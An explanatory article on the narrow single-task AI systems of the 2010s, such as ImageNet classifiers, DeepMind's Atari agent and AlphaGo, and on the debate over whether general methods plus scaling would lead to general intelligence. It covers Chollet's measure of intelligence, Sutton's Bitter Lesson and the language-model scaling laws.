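# Single-task AI systems of the 2010s and the arrival of multitask foundation models

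## What was narrow about AlphaGo, image classifiers and Atari agents

In the 2010s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers built programs that each did one hard task very well. Image classifiers named the object in a photograph. DeepMind, a Google laboratory in London, built an agent that learned to play Atari video games, and then AlphaGo, which beat professional players of the board game Go. None of these trained programs could do another's task. Many researchers inferred that general intelligence, the capacity to handle many unlike problems, was a separate, unsolved problem, and some of them came to dismiss worries about machines far more capable than people. Others expected the same learning methods to achieve much more with more computing power. Around 2018, foundation models began to spread. Developers train a foundation model once on broad data and then put it to many uses.

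The disagreement depends a good deal on which part of the earlier programs was narrow. Here, a *task* is a job with a fixed kind of input, a fixed kind of output and a measure of success, such as playing Go or labelling photographs. A *single-task system* is a trained program that does one such job, even if the method used to train it can be applied to many.

### Networks, weights and training signals

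All three programs relied on neural networks. A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own *weights*, adds up the results and passes on the total, commonly after replacing a negative total with zero. Such a unit, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's and b are its weights. Engineers choose the number of layers, inputs and outputs, but training sets the weights, so two networks with the same design can compute quite different things.

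Training usually starts from random weights and needs a *training signal*, a number L that measures how far the output was from what the engineers wanted. For each weight w, the training program works out how L would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces L: w ← w − α·∂L/∂w, where α sets the size of the step. It repeats this millions of times. The weights end up fitted to the signal, which may come from a correct label, a game score, or a win or loss.

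### An ImageNet classifier

ImageNet is a database of photographs sorted by the noun that describes them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) counts about 14 million images under 21,841 concepts. The organisers of the yearly competition that made the database famous used only 1,000 of those concepts, chosen so that none was a subcategory of another, and gave each photograph one correct label. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives "sea snake", "sandwich", "vase" and "leopard" as examples and puts this smaller set at more than 1.2 million images.

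A standard classifier for this competition takes in the pixels of a photograph and ends in a layer of 1,000 units, one per label. A last step turns the units' totals, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, into probabilities by assigning label k the value exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all labels. The training error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct label, so the error shrinks as p approaches 1.

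The probabilities always add up to 1, and the network has no output for anything outside its categories, so when given a chest X-ray it still divides all the probability among sea snakes, vases and the rest. It also has no output for where an object is or how many there are. The organisers treated locating objects as separate tasks with their own annotations and scoring. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 321 of the 1,000 categories changed when the organisers added a locating task in 2011, and that "New Zealand beach" was dropped because nobody could say where in a picture it began. A network trained on the 2010 list had no output for the new categories.

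### The Atari agent

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a reward and adjusts its weights to collect more reward later. DQN received only the raw screen pixels, the set of available actions and the game score (Kumaran and Hassabis, *From Pixels to Actions*, 2015). *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which reused the design, describes a small network with about 1.5 million weights that took in the last four frames and output one number for each action.

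That number, written Q(s, a), estimates how many points will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s, with later points counting somewhat less than immediate ones. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent takes action a, gains r points and arrives in situation s′, then Q(s, a) should have been close to r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where γ is a discount slightly below 1 and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Training reduces the squared difference between the two. DQN also stored past play and trained on random samples from it, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched this off.

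DQN used the same design and settings for 49 Atari games and beat earlier learning programs on 43 of them. It reached over 75% of a professional human player's level on more than half of the games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it.

The researchers trained a separate network from scratch for each of the 49 Atari games. Training on one game took 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second, and ran for roughly a week on one graphics processor. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states that a network trained for one game "could not play another game well".

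This narrowness has a different cause from the classifier's. Pong and Breakout screens have the same format, and if the games use the same actions, a network trained on Breakout will accept a Pong screen and produce a number for each action. Those numbers are no good for playing Pong because training fitted them to points scored in Breakout.

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game for Go, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²³ in chess, too many for any computer to check. AlphaGo reduced the search with two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* gave each possible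 move a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few. A *value network* estimated the winner from a position, so the search could stop well before the end of the game.

The policy network began as a classifier much like the one for photographs. Its input was a board position, and its label was the move a strong human player had made there. After training on some 28 million positions from an online Go server, it matched the human move 57% of the time on positions held back for testing. The team then copied the network and trained the copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

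For the value network, the team generated 30 million more games of self-play and took only one position from each, because training on every position from the human games had led the network to memorise results. With that training, its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the errors were almost equal, at about 0.23.

AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. Each simulated line of play started from the current position and followed, at every step, the move with the highest Q + u. Here Q is the average evaluation of that move so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus steered the search towards promising moves early on and shrank as visits increased. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate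 with the result of a fast, cruder playout to the end of the game. After the simulations, it played the move that the search had visited most. The search worked better with the policy trained on human moves than with the self-play copy, although the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and a larger version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The tree search was the part least tied to Go, since it mainly needs the rules of a game and some way to rate moves and positions. The networks were much more closely tied to the game. Silver and colleagues trained the value network for a compensation of exactly 7.5 points to the player who moves second, so its training did not cover even a common variation in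 the rules of Go.

### A chess position in AlphaGo's network

Suppose someone gives AlphaGo's policy network a chess position in which each side has moved its queen's pawn two squares forward and it is White's turn.

The network's input consists of 48 *planes*, each a 19 by 19 grid of zeros and ones. Three of them mark the player's own stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Most of the others record facts about Go, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones, how many stones a move would capture, and how recently a stone was played. If a chess position were entered into these planes, the board's 64 squares would fit into one corner and leave 297 points with no meaning. White's sixteen pieces would become identical stones, so exchanging the white king and queen would not change the three stone planes. No plane records the right to castle, a joint move of king and rook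 that a player can no longer make once the king has moved. An engineer could write chess facts into the planes meant for captures, but the network's weights were fitted to games in which those planes recorded the number of captured stones.

AlphaGo's output format is also unsuitable for chess. Its policy network gives one probability to each of the 361 points on the board, which is enough for Go, where a move places a new stone on a point. In this chess position, White can legally move a knight, a bishop, the queen or the king to the empty square d2. The first three moves are harmless, but the king move is rather foolish. A network that gives d2 a single probability can't distinguish between them.

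*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a later DeepMind network whose input and output formats suited chess. The input was 119 planes of 8 by 8, with separate planes for each of the six piece types on each side and others for castling rights and repeated positions. The output covered 4,672 possible moves, each defined by a starting square and a movement, so four moves to d2 from different squares had four separate outputs.

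### Reusing what a network has learned

*Transfer* occurs when training on one task makes performance on another better or faster. When the earlier training hurts performance, the transfer is negative. People constantly transfer what they have learned. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that someone playing Breakout for the first time already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall, whereas DQN began with pixels and a score.

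Engineers usually get transfer in a neural network in two stages. In *pretraining*, they train the network on broad data, often on a task nobody cares about for its own sake. In *fine-tuning*, they continue training it on the narrower task they do care about. With an ImageNet classifier, this can mean replacing the layer of 1,000 labels with a layer for the new labels and training again from the existing weights. AlphaGo's self-play network also started from weights learned from human games, though both stages trained it on Go.

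The cost of labels limits pretraining on collections like ImageNet. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to avoid this cost by taking the answers from the data itself, for instance by hiding a word in a sentence and training the network to predict it. The paper defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks.

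### Three things called "general"

Researchers have used the word "general" for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

A *general method* is a learning procedure that engineers can use on many tasks, training a new set of weights for each. Kumaran and Hassabis could call DQN a "general purpose learning agent" in this sense, although each trained network played only one game. AlphaZero, the system behind the chess network above, was general in the same way, with a separate instance trained for each board game.

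A *multitask model* performs many tasks with one set of weights. Bommasani and colleagues describe the field's history as a growth in what applications share. From the 1990s, applications could share a learning algorithm, from about 2010 they could also share a network design, and with foundation models such as GPT-3 they could share the trained model itself.

The last sense of "narrow" is about how quickly a system learns something new. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes skill at a task from the breadth of situations a system can handle. *Local generalization* means handling new cases of a familiar task, as AlphaGo did with Go positions absent from its training. *Broad generalization* means handling a wide category of tasks and environments without further human help. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for a scope as wide as human experience.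 He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, notes that training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance at chess or Go. DQN was a general method, but it learned slowly, training on 38 days of play per game.

Much of the dispute over narrow AI comes from confusing these senses. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Loukides and Lorica wrote that AlphaGo's software could not master chess, but that the same general approach "probably" could. The first statement is about a trained system and the second about a method, so both can be true. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, by contrast, the machine learning researcher John Langford questioned the reach of the method. He noted that searches based on random playouts happen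 to work unusually well in Go, and thought it unclear whether the algorithm would extend to board games where they do not.

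## The view that game champions showed nothing about general intelligence

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Some commentators took the result as a sign that general AI was close. Langford called a claim on the news site Slashdot that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs "nowhere close" to the truth. Over the next three years, several other researchers made the same case at greater length. Most admired the engineering and objected only to what people concluded from it.

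Their argument, put together from several writers, runs as follows:

1. The trained system does one task.
2. It succeeded because that task has features that most tasks lack.
3. Its skill does not carry over to other tasks.
4. So its success is no evidence about general intelligence, which will need other ideas.

Steps 1 and 3 are about trained networks. Step 2 is about how well a learning method suits a task, and step 4 is about what methods can eventually achieve.

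### One task per system

Nobody seriously disputed that each trained system did one task. Loukides and Lorica wrote that AlphaGo could not play chess or the quiz game Jeopardy "even on a basic level". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in the interview *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that researchers had so far built only "narrow savants that can do one thing super well". He saw variety as the hallmark of human intelligence, since the same person can play Go, cross a street and make a decent omelette.

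Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016) that such machines win partly because they are narrow. When two devices are otherwise equal, the one with less irrelevant equipment does the job better. A handaxe digs up roots better than a hand but can't hold a spear, and a hoe digs better still but cuts wood less well than a handaxe. Littman therefore expected machines to overtake people at any task that someone can define precisely. If he is right, Go is one more task at which machines have overtaken people, after earlier ones such as telephone switching and multiplying eight-digit numbers.

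### What Go offers a learning program

The AI researcher Andrey Kurenkov gave the most explicit list of what makes Go unusual in *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018). AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, studied no human games, according to Quanta Magazine (2018). Kurenkov granted that this was monumental work, but placed Go in the simplest category of AI problems, where the only difficulty is the huge number of possible moves. The table compares Go with Etzioni's omelette, made in a kitchen new to the cook, on the nine properties in Kurenkov's list.

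| Property | Go | An omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A move always has the same result | The same flick of the pan may fold the omelette or tear it |
| Discrete | Players choose among at most 361 points, in turns | Force, heat and hand position vary continuously |
| Static | The board waits while a player thinks | The eggs go on cooking |
| Fully observable | Every stone is in view | Closed cupboards hide the pan and the salt |
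| Fully known | The program has the complete rules | Nobody has written down complete rules for eggs and stoves |
| Single-agent | One network can play both sides | Other people walk in and move things |
| Episodic | Each game ends and the next starts from an empty board | A second attempt starts with fewer eggs and a dirty pan |
| Easy to simulate | A computer reproduces the game exactly | Simulators only approximate cooking |
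| Easy to score | The rules determine the winner | Diners disagree about what is decent |

"Single-agent" fits Go rather loosely, since the game has two players.

The last two properties matter a great deal because together they allow unlimited practice with a score for every attempt. A kitchen making one omelette every ten minutes, day and night, would need about 570 years to make 30 million, the number of self-play games used to train AlphaGo's value network, and a person would have to taste each omelette to score it.

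An accurate simulated kitchen would remove that obstacle. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) explains why robots had no such simulation. Learning programs at the time struggled to predict video more than a few frames ahead, and a robot planning a route might have to look ahead hundreds. But the article also points out that a robot looking for the exit of a building can reason about what kind of room lies behind a door without predicting the colour of the bathroom tiles. How hard a task is to simulate therefore depends partly on how much detail the planner needs.

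Kurenkov's list was a poor guide to which games AI would win next. In 2018 Kurenkov considered the video game Dota 2, which has most of the nine properties, "far beyond our grasp right now". In Dota 2, two teams of five play in real time and see only part of the map. By 2019 a program from the AI company OpenAI had beaten top human players, after training on 45,000 years of play. *On the Measure of Intelligence* adds that the program played a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and that players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. So the method could work despite hidden information and real-time play. Like Go, Dota 2 has a fast simulator and a clear winner, which suggests that these two properties mattered most.

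The Atari agent and the image classifiers also had plenty of scored examples, though they fit the full list less well. DQN started without the rules of its games, and ImageNet's photographs show the real world, but every game had a score and every photograph had a label. Etzioni made the same point by comparing AlphaGo, which learned from 30 million positions, with a student, who can't prepare for a test by studying 30 million old exam papers marked "successful" or "not successful".

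Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, added that such learning works best if the world stays as it was during training. Go's rules never change. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) contrasted Go with Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to track influenza. It did well at first but missed the peak of the 2013 season.

### Skill that stays with its task

Saying that a system's skill does not carry over to other tasks is a stronger claim than saying that it does only one task. A person who has only ever played Go also does one task, in a sense, but can use what they know elsewhere. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus listed things that a human Go player can do without starting again from scratch, none of which AlphaGo or its successors could do: play on a board of another size or shape, say whether the position is symmetrical, count whether Black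 has more stones than White, or suggest a move for someone who wants to lose territory.

Some of those failures come from fixed input and output formats, which engineers chose and can change. Marcus also had evidence that did not depend on formats, including tests in which small changes to the layout of Breakout made a later Atari agent fail. He proposed that future systems should meet a standard in which learning one shooting game improves performance on another with entirely different images and equipment. DQN's 49 separately trained networks would not count as general game playing by that standard.

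### Performance and competence

Many people saw a win at Go as a step towards general intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, had offered an explanation for this reaction the year before the match. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger*, Brooks (2015) distinguished *performance*, success at a specific task, from *competence*, the wider understanding that a person who performed the task would have.

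One of Brooks's examples is a network that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can write that label also knows where the baby is in the picture and how its eyes and feet should be arranged. They would recognise a collage of baby parts as a collage, while the network of 2015 might label it a baby. A robot also could not use the network to work out where to reach when changing a nappy. Similarly, a chess program of the time could beat any human player but could not explain to a pupil why one kind of move is better than another.

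Brooks returned to the subject in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), writing that when people hear of a machine performing a task, they assume it has the general competence they would expect of a person who could do the same. He repeats the passage in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*.

Skill at chess is usually evidence of general intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing the game and anyone who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that serve for other things too. Chollet makes this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* and adds that the inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. Chess involves planning, memory and analysis in humans, but a program can win through fast search without most of what people mean by those words.

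Probability theory makes the difference more exact. After a win, the odds that a player has general ability are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(win | general ability) / P(win | no general ability).

A person without general learning ability has almost no chance of becoming a champion, so a human champion's win is strong evidence of that ability. A machine without general ability may be about as likely to win as one with it, since engineers can build a champion directly, so its win may be only weak evidence. If Littman is right that irrelevant abilities slow a device down, the machine without general ability could even be more likely to win, and winning would count slightly against generality.

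### Buying skill with data or built-in knowledge

This reasoning underlies Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The definition applies to the learner, which Chollet calls an *intelligent system*, and not to the *skill program* it produces. In the Atari case, the learner would be the training procedure and the skill program would be the finished Breakout network.

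Developers can raise a program's skill in two ways, one of which is to supply more data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores past situations, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. A simulator can generate as many situations as the table needs, so the program could play any video game well. Adding entries would improve its play but not its crude method of handling new situations.

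The other way is to build in knowledge. Chollet's extreme case is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind, by contrast, presented AlphaGo Zero as a system that started as a blank slate. Marcus disagreed because its programmers had supplied the rules, the structure of the board, the tree search and a procedure that exploited the board's rotations and reflections. They left that procedure out for chess, where rotating the board changes the position. Marcus assumed that the Atari agent, which had no rules or tree search, could not have mastered Go, and he inferred that the built-in structure accounts for part of AlphaGo Zero's strength. This is plausible, but he had no experiment to confirm it.

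In simplified form, Chollet's formula gives each task a contribution of

value × average of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)],

and a system's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen range of tasks. The value reflects how much people care about a task. The other terms rest on a measure of information. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, let H(S) be its length, and let H(S | X) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when X is available as input. The terms are then:

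- *Priors*: [H(S) − H(S | learner at the start)] / H(S), the share of the solution that the learner contains before training.
- *Experience*: the relevant new information that the learner receives at each step of training, added up and divided by H(S).
- *Generalisation difficulty*: H(S | learner at the start, T) / H(S), where T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations.

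If T already solves the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. This happens with the lookup table when its training has covered every situation. If two learners reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, but one needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience, that learner gets half the score.

AlphaGo Zero would do badly on such a measure compared with a person. Kurenkov notes that a human beginner reads the rules, takes advice and remembers similar games, while the program needed orders of magnitude more games than any human player ever sees. In Marcus's example, someone told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 knows at once whether they have any. In 2018 Marcus saw no mechanism in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) for acquiring a concept from a definition like this.

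No program can compute H exactly for every input, so Chollet's formula can't be applied directly as a test, and he suggested using approximations. In the same paper, he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of unfamiliar puzzles that follows the general idea of the definition.

One objection is that sceptics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that each time a computer did something clever, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it was not thinking. Chollet answers that the critics had a point. He argues that the intelligence belonged to the engineers who worked out how to build the program, and that people mistake the program's skill for intelligence because a human player with the same skill had to learn it.

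This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also narrows what the definition can show. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure for anyone who only wants the task done. A developer with enough data could train a system to do a great many tasks well, and that system might be widely useful while scoring poorly on efficiency. Low intelligence in Chollet's sense therefore doesn't limit what a machine can do.

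### From one trained system to the limits of a method

The argument is sound as a claim about AlphaGo, which could only play Go and was not a general intelligence even after beating Lee Sedol. The last step is weaker because it moves from trained networks to the methods used to build them. The conclusion there is that the win showed nothing about what the same methods might do elsewhere, and that generality will require different ones.

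Evidence on whether the methods would generalize was already mixed when these critics were writing. Langford had doubted in 2016 that AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to other board games, but in December 2017 DeepMind reported that a closely related algorithm had mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. Kurenkov compared AlphaGo Zero with Deep Blue, whose technology hardly advanced AI beyond chess, but when he asked whether the newer techniques could go far beyond Go, he answered "Probably, yes". He considered deep learning and self-play inherently more general than hand-written rules. The computer scientist Michael Nielsen drew a similar contrast with Deep Blue soon after the match. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (2016), he argued that AlphaGo captured elements of human intuition and that this advance would have far-reaching consequences.

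Even Marcus took AlphaGo as evidence about methods. It combined neural networks with a hand-built tree search, which he regarded as close to the hybrid designs he had recommended for years. But as late as 2019, Chollet wrote that he knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

Critics could not infer from facts about Go that general intelligence needs other ideas, so they had to argue for that separately. In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI* (2016), the roboticist and entrepreneur Jean-Christophe Baillie argued that a general AI must make sense of the world for itself and develop its own internal meanings, whereas AlphaGo's designers had decided what every part of its input stood for. Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017) quotes his conclusion that there is "no AI without robotics".

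Langford's reason was more technical. DQN did poorly on about a quarter of its Atari games, and Langford suspected that the cause was its way of exploring, which was to try a random action now and then. If the first reward comes only after one particular sequence of 20 actions, with four options at each step, purely random play would find it about once in a trillion (4²⁰) attempts. Researchers had known since the 1990s how to explore far more efficiently, but their methods kept a separate table entry for each situation and did not work with neural networks. Langford considered exploration only one of several unsolved problems.

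In 1997 Marcus trained small neural networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on every odd number. When the input was 15, for instance, they gave 14. Adding units or layers did not help.

The training rule explains the result. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, and every even number ends in 0. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it, so the weights on the last digit's input, which was always 0, never changed. Training also corrected the last output unit whenever it gave anything but 0. The network therefore learned to copy the first three digits and output 0 for the fourth, which was correct for every training example. People who see the same examples tend to infer the rule "repeat the number".

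Marcus concluded from this and later work that neural networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and fail on inputs that differ more. He called this the main reason to look for other kinds of solution, and proposed combining neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols. His conclusion is the best support the critics gave for the last step, because it concerns the learning method itself.

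Its practical importance, however, depends on how much of the world the training examples leave out. Marcus accepted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. But he argued that real data are always limited, and asked what training set would cover freeing a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. He also considered a proposal by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and others to train networks to predict the next frame of a video, which needs no human labels. Marcus thought this useful, but he expected the resulting systems to still need large amounts of data and saw no progress towards open-ended inference. Large language models are trained in much the same way, except that they predict the next word of a text.

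## The view that general methods and more computing power would suffice

AlphaGo's critics expected general intelligence to require new ideas, while their main opponents expected existing learning methods, or close variants, to achieve it with far more data and computing power. Some of the best early evidence for the second view came from DeepMind, which spent the years after the match with Lee Sedol removing the parts of AlphaGo that were specific to Go.

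### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo learned from human games, and its input planes recorded facts about Go that its programmers had chosen. These included whether a move captures or escapes by a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board, according to notes from the University of Alberta. Each successor relied less on human games and knowledge than the one before.

| Program | What it dropped | What engineers still supplied |
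|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games; input planes about captures and ladders; fast playouts | The rules; the symmetries of the board |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetries; search settings tuned for Go; the assumption that every game has a winner | The rules, which also shaped the input and output planes |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules inside the search | The legal moves in the current position; the score or result; input formats |

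In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero could improve without imitating human players. Its single network took a position and output move probabilities p and an estimate v of the game's result. At every turn of a self-play game, the program ran a tree search guided by the network, and the search's visit counts gave a second set of move probabilities, π. Because the search looked ahead, π usually favoured better moves than p. Training moved p towards π and v towards the actual result z by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The improved network then made the next round of searches stronger.

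After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm with human games and hand-built features added. Human knowledge was evidently no longer necessary, although it could have saved some time. AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders, which are among the first things a human beginner learns, only late in training. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the changes made the program stronger and more general.

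AlphaZero then used the same network design and almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo at shogi with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. These results answered Langford's doubt about other board games and weakened the suggestion that the method worked only because Go suited it, since chess suits it less well. AlphaGo's type of network detects local patterns that mean the same thing anywhere on the board, but in chess a queen can cross the board in one move, and a pawn's possible moves depend on its row.

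*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained separate weights for each game.

The next step was to replace the rules supplied to the program with learned functions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which uses three. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, s. The second takes s and a possible action, and returns the expected reward and a new list, s′. The third takes any such list and returns move probabilities and a value. By applying the second function repeatedly, MuZero can look many moves ahead without being given the game's rules. The list s need not describe the board in any recognisable way, as long as it leads to accurate predictions.

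MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the previous best learning agent on 42 of 57 Atari games, so a single method now covered both the board games and the video games of the 2010s. MuZero showed that known rules, one of the nine convenient properties Kurenkov had found in Go, were unnecessary. But its learned model still assumed that every action had one definite result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero also had to be trained separately for each game.

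### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from 70 years of such cases. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan their projects as if the amount available were fixed. The obvious way to improve a program is then to add what people know about the task, and this always helps at first. Later the gains level off, and the added knowledge can complicate the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. The breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search or learning instead. Sutton found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

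Sutton also had a reason to expect the pattern to continue. He argued that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects and symmetry, are endlessly complex because the world is, so nobody will finish writing them down. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such ideas.

In his essay, Sutton counts Deep Blue's win over Kasparov as a victory for massive search, whereas Chollet used the same machine as an extreme case of built-in knowledge. Both descriptions fit, since programs like it combined very fast search with position features designed by human experts. AlphaZero is a better example for Sutton because it dropped those features and kept the search.

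Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved elsewhere. The standard image classifiers worked because people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Without that design, learning would have required many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose the network's structure, planned its training and labelled the photographs. The network performed worse where they left out something that human vision has. Brooks's example is a classifier that mistook a taped stop sign for a speed limit sign, which no driver would do because stop signs are red. He also objected to the money and energy required. Progress in chips was slowing, only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs, and a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. He wanted researchers to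 compare the total cost of each approach, including the human work.

An experiment in the AlphaGo Zero paper supports Brooks's first point. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games to measure the effect of two design changes that people had devised. A different layer structure added over 600 points to the program's playing strength, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. On the rating scale they used, a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games.

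But that design then worked for chess and shogi too, while a ladder detector is useless outside Go. Brooks is right that general methods still take ingenuity, and Sutton can accept this, since his essay grants that vision networks keep some built-in structure. The evidence from games favours Sutton's view that ingenuity lasts longer when it goes into general methods. Scaling might become unaffordable, as Brooks's complaint about cost suggests, but it could still work for anyone who can pay.

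### Scaling laws

Sutton's essay gave no figures for how much improvement extra computation would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this for language models, networks that learn to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. As with the image classifier, the error on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of this error is the *loss*, L. For models with N weights and ample training text, the researchers found

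L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

A model with 1 billion weights should therefore have a loss of about 2.38, and one with 10 billion about 1.99, which means the typical probability given to the correct token rises from about 9% to 14%. Doubling the model's size cuts the loss by around 5%, and halving the loss requires a model roughly 9,000 times as large. The loss followed similar curves as the amount of text or computation grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exact shape of the network mattered little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But all of these models used the same basic design, the Transformer, which researchers had invented only in 2017.

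These curves let a developer estimate the return on a larger training run before paying for it. They also raised the question of how to divide a budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice looks odd at first, because the group's own formulas show the loss falling slightly faster with more text than with more weights. Kaplan's group favored size on the grounds that larger models learn more from each token.

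Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported a different answer, based on over 400 trained models. The earlier advice for ten times the computation was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed part of the disagreement to the schedule by which training programs make smaller adjustments to the weights as training proceeds. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all runs and measured losses partway through, while the adjustments were still large. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, which distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and amount of text.

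To test the new rule, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as their earlier model Gopher. They gave Chinchilla 70 billion weights, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a test of many school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

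The revision kept the main finding that loss falls predictably with scale, but it made data more important. Chinchilla used 20 tokens for each weight, and at that ratio a model with a trillion weights would need 20 trillion tokens. Marcus had objected that real data are always limited, and under the new rule models would reach that limit sooner. Hoffmann and colleagues also added a constant to their formula for the loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the number of tokens. The constant E represents the unpredictability of text itself, which scaling cannot remove.

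### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Its loss kept falling along the predicted curve, and it could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern took these results as support for an old and unpopular idea, that intelligence results when simple networks with simple learning rules are trained on enough varied experience. On this view, abilities that seem to require clever designs develop on their own in a large enough network.

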